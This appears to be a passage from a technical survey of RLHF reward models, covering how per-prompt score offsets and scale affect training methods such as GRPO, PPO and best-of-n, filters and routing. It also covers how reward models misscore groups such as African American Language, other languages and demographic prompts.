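Suppose instead that quality within each format is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the reward model scores this variation perfectly. The bias towards bullet points and their share at each $\beta$ are the same as before, but the gains within each format now outweigh the loss from choosing the wrong format. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, 94% of answers are in bullet points and the average true reward has risen from −0.05 to 0.15. A developer who checked only average quality would see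 an improvement of 0.2 and might be satisfied, although optimising a reward model without the bias would have raised it by nearly 0.7.

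## Deciding whether a use depends on absolute reward values

The bias towards bullet points distorted the gap between two answers to the same prompt. A prompt offset doesn't change that gap, so it harms only the uses of a reward model that depend on absolute reward values, meaning those that treat scores from different prompts as comparable.

### What a prompt offset leaves unchanged

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and define new scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt in any way at all. For two responses to the same prompt,

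$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on such differences, so adding $c(x)$ doesn't change it on any pair. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the response the rater chose has the higher score, depends only on the sign of the difference, so it doesn't change either. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate for the prompt, and adding $c(x)$ to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate that is.

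For the KL-regularised optimum, put the new scores into the formula for the optimal policy:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}} = \pi^*(y\mid x).$$

The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO fixes the offset by convention, using the one equivalent function whose normalising constant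 $Z(x)$ equals one on every prompt.

The proof does not cover response-group bias, which changes the gaps between rewards. It also does not cover differences in scale, which change the loss and affect the optimal policy as a change in $\beta$ would.

### Where the level of a score comes from

Since the loss is the same for every $c(x)$, no number of comparisons can determine which offset is right. Comparing two answers to a medical question doesn't show whether the better one is as good as some answer to a coding question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit on what preference data can identify.

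A trained network still produces an overall score level for each prompt. The loss pushes the scores of two responses apart, and their average moves only as a side effect of shared parameters. The level is therefore a by-product of the pretrained language model, the added output layer and the mix of training prompts. Subtracting one constant so that scores average zero over a whole dataset does not change the differences between prompts.

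Absolute reward values can follow a regular pattern even though they are a by-product of training. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether one can predict a language model's average score on a prompt before it answers. They took 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and scored them with three reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. On half of the prompts, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the average score from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers summarising the prompt's text. On the other half, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance for an OpenAssistant reward model, 29% to 45% for GRM-2B and 22% to 44% for InternLM.

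Hasanaliyev and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because any offset would have fitted the comparisons equally well. They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network towards one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

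Levels can be predictable without being correct. For example, an offset of two points on all coding prompts would be very easy to predict from an embedding. For the InternLM reward model, the formula did about as badly on instruction-following prompts as guessing their average, so part of its overall success probably came from differences between kinds of prompt. The experiment can't separate real differences in quality from offsets, but other evidence suggests that the levels contain some of both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that removing the levels can make selection across prompts worse.

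### Which uses depend on it

Some researchers conclude that absolute reward values should play no part. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, advise against comparing responses to different prompts and say that an ideal training algorithm would ignore any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to training coding agents. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to attempts at the same task and standardises them within that group, because the scores do not measure quality on a common scale across tasks.

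This is right about what comparison data can support, but correct ranking is not enough for every use. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies under a KL penalty. Many common pipelines also use absolute reward values, often because a step that looks like routine normalisation mixes scores from different prompts. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that poor calibration between prompts can destabilise training for this reason.

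The training methods in the table below subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each response's score to get its advantage. They then update the policy, making responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. PPO usually trains a separate value network to predict the score, and REINFORCE++ uses the average over a whole batch of prompts. Batch-wide whitening subtracts the batch's average and divides by its standard deviation. "Scale" here means a positive factor that differs between prompts.

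| Use | Does a prompt offset matter? | Does scale matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | No | It needs only the order of responses to one prompt |
| GRPO, dividing by the prompt's standard deviation | No | No | The subtraction removes the offset and the division removes the factor |
| GRPO without the division | No | Yes | Stretched scores produce larger updates |
| PPO with a learned value baseline | Until the value network has learned it | Yes | The baseline can absorb an offset but not a stretched gap |
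| Global baseline or batch-wide whitening | Adds noise, and whitening shrinks the signal | Yes | Prompts share one baseline |
| Filtering a pooled dataset | Yes | Yes | Responses to different prompts compete |
| Fixed acceptance or safety threshold | Yes | Yes | The cut-off is a level |
| Weighted sum of several rewards | No | Yes | The offsets add up to one offset, but the factors change the trade-off |
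| Constraint on an average score | Yes | Yes | The limit is a level |
| Routing a prompt to one of several models | No | Yes, if cost counts | All models answer the same prompt, but reward competes with price |
| Stopping on mean reward | If there is a target level or the prompts change | Yes | The mean combines levels from all the prompts |

A developer can test a use that isn't listed by drawing a random number for each prompt, adding it to all of that prompt's scores, and repeating the procedure with the same random seed. If the outcome changes, the use depends on absolute values. Multiplying each prompt's scores by a random positive number instead tests whether the use depends on their scale.

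### A global baseline with few samples

With a baseline $b(x)$, the policy gradient for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more likely. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) uses a standard identity to show that any baseline leaves the average update unchanged:

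$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A prompt offset is a baseline with the opposite sign, so it averages out in the same way. But the average covers every response the policy could produce, and a training step uses only a few.

Suppose half the prompts in a large batch are like P and half are like Q. Each prompt has a good response that scores 1 and a bad one that scores −1, and the policy produces them equally often. If the reward model adds 3 points to every response to the prompts like P, the batch average rises from 0 to 1.5.

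| Sampled response | Score | Advantage with the global baseline | Advantage with the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, good | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| P, bad | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Q, good | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Q, bad | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |

With the global baseline, both responses to P have positive advantages, so a step that samples the bad one makes it more likely. On Q, a step that samples the good response makes it less likely.

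This still averages out. When the good and bad responses are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of the good response is 0.5 for the good response and −0.5 for the bad one. After these gradients are multiplied by the advantages, a good sample on P contributes 1.25 and a bad one −0.25, for an average of 0.5. On Q, a good sample contributes −0.25 and a bad one 1.25, so the average is again 0.5. With each prompt's own mean as the baseline, every sample contributes exactly 0.5. The expected update is the same under both baselines, but under the global baseline half of the individual samples push in the wrong direction. With four samples per prompt, the combined update for P points the wrong way only if all four responses are bad, which happens one time in 16.

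Two common refinements, whitening and PPO's limits on policy updates, make the offset matter more. Whitening divides by the batch's standard deviation, which the offset has raised from 1 to 1.8, so the difference between good and bad responses shrinks by 45% on every prompt, including those with correct scores. If the KL penalty is not divided as well, it becomes stronger relative to the reward. PPO limits how far an update can change a response's probability, and the limit depends on the sign of the advantage. The identity above covers only the plain policy gradient, so an offset that changes the signs of advantages may also change the average update under these limits.

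How much this harms real training is uncertain. In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the error of a global baseline while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They approximated the correct baseline for each prompt by averaging the rewards of 256 attempts. Their method samples one new response per prompt and uses the rest of the batch to estimate a separate baseline for each prompt. This reduced the mean squared error by 69% compared with REINFORCE++. They report that the resulting policies often did better than those from other methods that sample once per prompt. A program checked the answers, so the differences between prompts came from difficulty and rewards had to stay between 0 and 1. A reward model's offsets have no such limit and could do more damage, but they did not test this.

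Some evidence also suggests that noisy updates are tolerable. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that language models in RLHF are much less prone to destructively large and noisy updates than the systems PPO was designed for. In its experiments, the variant with the least bias and the most variance earned the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, goes further and claims that separate baselines for each prompt can cause overfitting on simple prompts and make the reward easier to exploit, whereas batch-wide normalisation makes training more stable.

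Sampling several responses per prompt also has a drawback. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) considers batches with a fixed number of responses, so sampling eight responses per prompt instead of one leaves room for an eighth as many prompts. The paper proves that the gradient's variance then stays the same or rises, if the baseline is equally good in both cases. This is a reason to find each prompt's baseline with little compute, not to share one baseline between prompts.

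A direct test would add a known offset to a reward model's scores and compare the resulting policies, but none of these experiments does this. Judging by the arithmetic, the harm should be greatest when offsets are large compared with the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, and each prompt has only one sampled response.

### Learned baselines and pairwise training

Wu and colleagues show why PPO is not invariant to adding an offset to each prompt's rewards, even though a value network can in principle learn the offset and subtract it. Suppose two training runs start with the same value network $V$, but the first uses reward $r$ and the second uses $r + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the offset for prompt $x$. The advantage is $r - V$ in the first run and $r + c(x) - V$ in the second, so the first updates differ. They would match only if the second run's value network already predicted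 $c(x)$ more on every prompt. PPO can therefore give different results for two reward models that contain the same information about preferences.

The discrepancy should fade as the value network learns, at least on kinds of prompt that are common in training. A value network that starts as a copy of the reward model may also have much of the offset from the beginning. The theorem shows that the updates differ, but it doesn't show that the final policy is worse.

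Wu and colleagues propose a pairwise version of PPO, called P3O, which never uses a level. For each prompt the policy produces two responses, and before any clipping the update follows

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\Big].$$

If $y_1$ scores higher, the update raises its probability relative to $y_2$'s, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Multiplying out the terms gives the ordinary policy gradient, but here the offset cancels within each pair rather than only on average.

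P3O achieved a better trade-off than PPO between proxy reward and KL divergence in tests on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because P3O also has no value network and treats a whole response as one action, while PPO assigns credit to individual tokens. Either change could explain the gain.

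Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, avoid absolute scores in the reward model itself. Their model compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, called the anchor, and estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better. It makes this estimate with the two answers in each order and uses the average as the reward, so a copy of the anchor always gets exactly 0.5.

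Using a probability as the reward also limits the benefit of extreme scores. If two answers are one point apart and the weaker one matches the anchor, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.73. If they beat the anchor by 5 and 6 points, their rewards differ by only 0.004. Xu and colleagues see this as protection against over-optimising prompts on which the policy already does well. It also makes training depend on the quality of the anchor. On a prompt with a poor anchor, nearly every answer earns a reward close to 1 and the policy learns little. Reward levels therefore still differ between prompts, but now because the anchors differ in quality.

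The anchor causes a further problem because the policy doesn't receive it as input. Giving it to the value network makes the network's predictions refer to a situation that the policy is not in, but withholding it prevents the network from accurately predicting how often the policy's answer will beat the anchor. Xu and colleagues tried both options, and for the second they trained an additional reward model that scores single answers. They report that the complete system outperformed conventional RLHF on internal and public benchmarks, but it combines a new kind of reward model with a new training algorithm, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

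### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a prompt's sampled scores and usually divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model multiplies all the scores by $a$ and adds $c$, both changes disappear:

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's advantages the same overall size, however far apart the scores were. Suppose a policy gives four equally good answers to an easy question, and the reward model gives 3.00 to the three written in paragraphs and 3.01 to the one in bullet points. The standard deviation is 0.0043, so the bulleted answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. It would get the same advantage if it really were five points better and had scored 8. A response-group bias of a hundredth of a point therefore determines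 what the policy learns from this prompt.

More generally, suppose that true quality varies between the responses to a prompt with standard deviation $\tau$, and that independent errors have standard deviation $s$. Errors then account for a share $s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the variance in scores. If $s$ is 0.3, the share is 8% when $\tau$ is 1 and 90% when $\tau$ is 0.1. Nearly equal responses have scores that are closer together, so they would produce smaller updates without the division. The division gives a prompt where errors make up 90% of the variance as much influence as one where they make up 8%.

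Dividing by $\sigma$ also weakens the KL penalty when scores are close. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of GRPO in which the penalty is a separate term that isn't divided by $\sigma$. For the four answers above, dividing the scores by 0.0043 has the same effect on that update as cutting $\beta$ by a factor of about 230.

Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains. The constant helps with noise only if it's about as large as the noise. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the bulleted answer's advantage from 1.73 to 0.07. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* instead standardises first and then suppresses advantages close to zero. This removes small differences within a group, but would probably leave an advantage of 1.73 in place. *Reinforcement Learning*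 describes another variant, which subtracts the prompt's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This removes offsets without inflating the differences between nearly equal scores, but differences in scale between prompts remain.

Pan and colleagues criticise standardisation for a different reason. In their example, a user asks for a brief and practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. After standardisation, the good answer's advantage is −0.15 and the bad one's is 1.66. They blame standardisation for amplifying the bad score, but subtracting the average pushes the good answer below zero, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces the bad answer's advantage from 11 to 1.66. The underlying error is a response-group bias, which no adjustment for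 the prompt's level or scale can remove.

### Filters, thresholds and constraints

When developers pool responses to many prompts and keep those with the highest scores, an offset directly affects which responses they keep. For example, suppose two responses to prompt P have true qualities of 0.2 and 0.4, and two responses to prompt Q have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.8. The reward model's scores match these qualities, except that it adds 1 to the score of each response to P.

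| Response | True quality | Score | Score minus the prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, weaker | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| P, better | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Q, weaker | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Q, better | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With correct scores, a filter that keeps the top half would keep both responses to Q, whose mean quality is 0.7. With the offset, the filter keeps both responses to P, whose mean quality is 0.3, worse than the 0.5 expected from choosing at random. Pairwise accuracy within prompts is 100% in both cases, so a benchmark that measures only that accuracy would not detect the problem.

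An offset below 0.2 changes nothing. If the offset is between 0.2 and 0.6, the filter keeps the better response to each prompt, and the mean quality is 0.6. If the offset is above 0.6, the filter keeps both responses to P.

Subtracting each prompt's mean also keeps the better response to each prompt, whatever the offset. The result is much better than 0.3 but not as good as 0.7, because the subtraction discards the fact that both answers to Q are better than both answers to P. Subtracting the means protects against offsets but also removes any real difference in quality between prompts, so whether it helps depends on how much of the variation in the means is real.

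Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. If developers release only answers that score above 1, both answers to P pass and both answers to Q fail. In a safety filter, an offset that raises scores on medication questions could let through harmful answers to those questions, even though the reward model ranks each harmful answer below the safe alternatives. Developers can avoid this by setting a threshold on the difference between two scores. For example, they could release an answer only if it scores at least one point more than a standard refusal of the same request. The offset then cancels, but any bias for or against refusals shifts the effective threshold.

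When an objective includes several rewards, the effect of an offset depends on how the objective combines them. If developers train on a fixed weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, the offsets of the two scores add up to one prompt offset. But if they maximise helpfulness subject to an average safety score of at least 2, an extra point on half of the prompts allows the true average to fall to 1.5. Developers often enforce such a constraint by adjusting the weight on safety until the average meets the limit. Inflated safety scores on medical prompts then lower the safety weight everywhere, and the policy can become less safe on coding prompts that the reward model scores correctly. A rule that rewards helpfulness only when the safety score passes a cut-off has the problems of thresholds described above.

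### Routing between models and stopping

A router decides which of several language models should answer a prompt, usually to avoid paying for a large model when a small one would do. Hasanaliyev and colleagues use their predictions of average reward for this purpose. For each model $i$ they predict its average score $\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x)$ on the prompt, and choose the model with the highest value of

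$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x) - \lambda\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the model's cost, which they take to be proportional to its number of parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. The reward model's offset for the prompt is part of every model's average score, so it can't change which model comes out on top. It even cancels in the predictions, as long as the formulas for all the models use the same training prompts, because the fitting method is linear and an offset shifts all the predictions equally.

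A scale error can change a router's choice when the router weighs the difference between two models' scores against their difference in cost. Suppose a large model's answers are truly 0.5 points better than a small model's on both coding and medical prompts, and the difference in cost is worth 0.7 points, so the small model should answer both. If the reward model doubles all scores on coding prompts, the large model's lead there becomes 1 point, and the router sends it every coding question. An offset cancels when the router subtracts one score from the other, but it would matter if the router used a cut-off, such as calling the large model whenever the small one's predicted score falls below 3.

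In tests with five Llama and Gemma models, this router offered better combinations of reward and cost than sending all prompts to one model or choosing a model at random. For two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that chose the best model for the prompt's true category. These tests used the same reward models to guide the router and to measure its success, so a bias towards one language model's style would count as an improvement. Hasanaliyev and colleagues partly address this with a second test on multiple-choice questions with known answers, where the router nearly matched the category rule. Neither test shows that reward levels are comparable between prompts, because choosing a model doesn't require them to be.

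A similar distinction applies when developers use the mean reward to decide when to stop training. On a fixed set of prompts, the offsets add the same constant to the mean at every checkpoint, so they don't affect whether it rises or falls. If the mix of prompts changes between batches, the offsets can shift the mean without any change in the policy. For example, if medical prompts have an offset of 2 and their share increases from 50% to 60%, the offset adds 0.2 to the mean. A rule that stops training when the mean reaches a set value depends on the offsets even if the prompts stay the same.

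## Finding the groups that reward models misscore

Nobody can test a reward model on every possible group, because prompts and responses can be sorted by topic, language, length, tone, user and any combination of these. Developers can narrow the list by considering what would cause a reward model to misscore a group and where researchers have already measured a problem. Three causes stand out. Some groups are rare in preference data, some surface features predict raters' choices only in some contexts, and training combines the judgments of raters who disagree.

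### When a score gap is an error

A lower average score for one group doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong about it. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average scores between demographic groups for eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. All eight showed statistically significant differences, and most had a similar pattern of high and low scores. But the comparison doesn't hold content fixed, so the texts for different groups may differ in quality. The similar pattern could come from a bias the models share because they were trained on similar data, or from a real difference that they all detect.

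Researchers can test whether a gap in scores between groups is an error by matching content, for example by scoring the same response under two versions of a prompt. They can also check whether the scores agree equally well in each group with outside labels, such as correct answers or raters' choices.

Even when two prompts differ by one word, a difference in score is not always a mistake, so matching content still requires a judgement about which differences should count. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model then labelled the pairs, following a policy developed with domain experts. Under the policy, a request for cooking instructions should get the same answer in both versions, while requests for notable female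 filmmakers and notable male filmmakers should get different answers. For advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable. About a third of the pairs did not require the same answer.

The design of a test also determines which uses of the reward model its results apply to. A test that scores one fixed response under different prompts detects a shift in the level of the score. The shift can distort selection across prompts, but the test can't show whether it is the same for every response, so it can't establish whether the shift affects optimisation. A test that scores different responses to the same prompt detects response-group bias, which steers optimisation and also distorts selection across prompts, because overscored responses pass filters more often.

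### Groups that are rare in preference data

Training minimises the average loss over all comparisons, so a group that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight. If a reward model is right on 80% of ordinary comparisons and 50% of those in the rare group, which is chance, its overall accuracy is 79.7%. Failing on the rare group has so little effect on the training loss or a pooled benchmark score that there is not much reason to fix the problem based on either.

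The rare group may also have too few comparisons to learn from. If it makes up one per cent of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, it has 1,000, about half the number that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The reward model then has to apply what it learned from other groups, and how well this works depends on how similarly it represents the groups.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They then converted all three texts from White Mainstream English, their term for the standard dialect, into AAL, using rules for grammar and for spelling that reflects pronunciation. They kept the original labels, assuming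 that the preferred response was still the better one.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal in the standard version, but in the AAL version it preferred a response that gave out a PIN.

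The prompt and both responses are in AAL, so the group varies between prompts. Shifting both responses' scores by the same amount would not have lowered accuracy, so the errors are in how the model ranks responses to the same prompt. They can therefore affect which responses optimisation favours, as well as distort selection across prompts.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAL in preference datasets explains part of the drop. This is plausible, and they confirmed the scarcity with a dialect classifier, but they did not retrain a reward model with more AAL to see whether the drop shrank. Some of the drop could also come from unnatural text produced by the conversion, rather than from the dialect. AAL speakers rated texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. The test also leaves out the common case where a user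 writes in AAL and both candidate answers are in standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) includes a control for unfamiliar-looking text, though it tested language models answering reasoning questions, not reward models. Rewriting the questions in AAL, which Yang calls African American Vernacular English, lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. This suggests that unfamiliar-looking text is not the whole explanation.

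Yang also found that the disadvantage begins before preference training. Nine base models, not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions, all predicted AAL text less well than the same content in standard English. Yang also compared gradients, the parameter changes that each text would cause in training. The gradients for the same problem written in two dialects had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. If reward models behave the same way, they may learn less about AAL from comparisons in standard English than the shared content would suggest. However, deleting 15% of the characters had almost the same effect, so the result isn't specific to dialect.

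Languages other than English pose the same problem on a larger scale. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 preference examples into 23 languages and found that reward models were less accurate outside English, with higher accuracy in languages that have more available text. As with AAL, the group varies between prompts and the reward models misrank responses, so the errors can affect both optimisation and selection. Accuracy also rose with better translations, so part of the gap comes from the test material. A fair test for a language needs prompts and responses written by its speakers.

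### Surface features whose value depends on context

Longer answers are often better when a user asks for instructions and worse when a user asks for a quick fact. Suppose that 80% of the training pairs come from contexts where raters choose the longer answer 75% of the time, and 20% from contexts where they choose it 30% of the time. Overall, raters choose the longer answer 66% of the time. A reward model that learned one value for length from these pairs would give the longer answer a lead of

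$$\log\frac{0.66}{0.34} = 0.66 \text{ points.}$$

The correct lead is 1.10 points in the common context and −0.85 in the rare one. The reward model therefore scores long answers 0.44 points too low where they usually help and 1.51 points too high where they usually don't. The error is larger in the rare context because the average lead is closer to the correct lead in the common one.

A large network can learn to score a feature differently in different contexts, but only if it has enough comparisons from each context and can distinguish the contexts. Features that usually indicate a good answer are therefore worth testing in contexts where they shouldn't raise the score. Obvious examples are length, formatting and agreement with the user. Demir and colleagues cite evidence that preference models favour answers that match a user's stated views. That may be harmless in a conversation about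 taste but not when the user has a fact wrong.

The most informative way to test for style bias is to vary style separately from correctness. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs correct answers with subtly incorrect ones and writes each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. When style favoured the wrong answer, the leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Because style varies between responses to the same prompt and the correctness labels come from outside the reward model, this result shows response-group bias rather than only a score gap. Newer models may do better.

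Optimisation can exploit such a bias. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

Dialect is another feature of style that can affect a response's score. In a separate experiment, Mire and colleagues kept the prompts in AAL and compared the scores of standard English responses with those of their AAL versions. All 17 reward models scored the standard English versions higher on average, with effect sizes (the average gap divided by a standard deviation) from 0.34 to 0.85. When the prompts were in standard English, the gap was about as large, from 0.39 to 0.96. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in.

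It is harder to tell whether this gap is an error, even though the content matches. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English, including less trustworthy and less suited to its role. A reward model that prefers standard English answers might agree with some of these users. The gap is an error only to the extent that AAL speakers value the two versions equally or prefer the AAL one, and the benchmark does not include their ratings of the two versions.

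The result also depends on which texts are used. Mire and colleagues repeated their general comparison of the two dialects on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with standard English versions. Six reward models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts are more natural, but they had no prompts, so the reward models scored each one as a reply to an empty message. Neither set of texts closely resembles real conversations between AAL speakers and an assistant.

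The result also depends on how the group is defined. On the same human-written texts, the researchers also used a classifier that gives each text a graded AAL score. By this measure, nine reward models rather than six gave lower scores to texts with more AAL features. The graded measure compares texts with different content, so the result may partly reflect what people were writing about.

Scores for single words are an even less reliable guide. Yang asked reward models to score individual word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than fragments found only in standard English. Yang found no consistent preference for dialect in full reasoning problems, so a developer who relied on the fragment scores alone could wrongly conclude that reward models favour dialect.

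### The same answer under different prompts

For full problems, Yang used a dataset of reasoning questions written in both standard English and AAL. Ten reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters scored the same correct answer after each version of the question. For eight of them, the average gap between the two scores differed significantly from zero.

The direction of the gap changed with the task. Averaged over the reward models, the answer scored 0.43 points higher after the standard English version of algorithm questions than after the AAL version, but 0.08 points lower for logic and 0.14 lower for planning. The gap of 0.04 for mathematics was not significant. The direction also changed with training stage. In one family of reward models, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of standard English to 0.19 in favour of AAL when the underlying language model had been instruction-tuned.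 All these effects were small compared with the spread of the gaps.

These gaps are probably errors, because the content matches and the answer is correct in both cases. The group varies between prompts, so a filter on pooled scores would keep slightly too many answers to some questions and too few to others. Yang scored only one answer per question, so we can't tell whether a wrong answer would have shifted by the same amount. If it would have, the gap is a pure prompt offset and can't affect best-of-n or GRPO.

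Demir and colleagues can separate these possibilities because they scored many responses. They took the pairs of prompts that should get the same answer and sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a small language model. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters then scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only responses without words that would need changing between versions, such as "she" or "black", so the scored text was identical.

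The same response scored higher under the white version of the prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%. The size of the gap depended on which prompt the response had originally answered:

| | White minus black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 |
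| Shift shared by all responses | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Bonus for answering one's own prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. If $c$ is the shared shift and $b$ is the bonus a response gets under its own prompt, the gap is $c+b$ for responses written for the white or male prompt and $c-b$ for the others. The average of the two gaps is $c$, and half their difference is $b$.

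The shared shift is a prompt offset. It would make a pooled filter favour answers to prompts about white people and men, but GRPO removes it. GRPO doesn't remove the bonus, because the bonus differs between responses to the same prompt. Among equally good responses to a question about a woman, those that resemble what the language model writes for women score higher on average. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a bonus of 0.15 points multiplies the odds of such a response by about 4.5 in the optimal policy.

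The measured bonus may understate the problem, because the test excluded every response that mentioned race or gender in a way that would need changing. The gap also varied a lot between prompts. For race, its typical size, ignoring sign, was 0.51 points, about twice the average shift of 0.24, so subtracting 0.24 from every score under a white prompt would leave large errors on individual prompts.

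Demir and colleagues then used ordinary GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy against this reward model. To compare responses written for either group, they swapped the demographic words and scored the responses under the same prompt. At the start of training, the two sets of responses scored about the same. After training, the responses written for the group named in the prompt scored clearly higher. Three language models acting as judges also found more stereotypes, changes of tone and unrequested comments about demographics.

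This is good evidence that a small bias within prompts can shape a policy, but it comes from one reward model. The starting policy also had unusually little demographic bias, because it had been fine-tuned only on conversations that didn't mention people. The judges agreed only moderately after correcting for chance agreement.

A related test changes the response instead. According to Demir and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found that reward models change their preferences when a statement such as "I am a woman" comes before otherwise identical responses. The stated group varies between responses, so the bias can directly affect which responses optimisation favours.

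### Raters who disagree

A reward model can also fail a group of people whose views are well represented in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the criterion they had in mind. They prove that fitting one reward to such data orders the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

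To see why, take one prompt and suppose that raters compare every pair of responses equally often. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, changing the score $r(a)$ slightly has no effect on the loss, which gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

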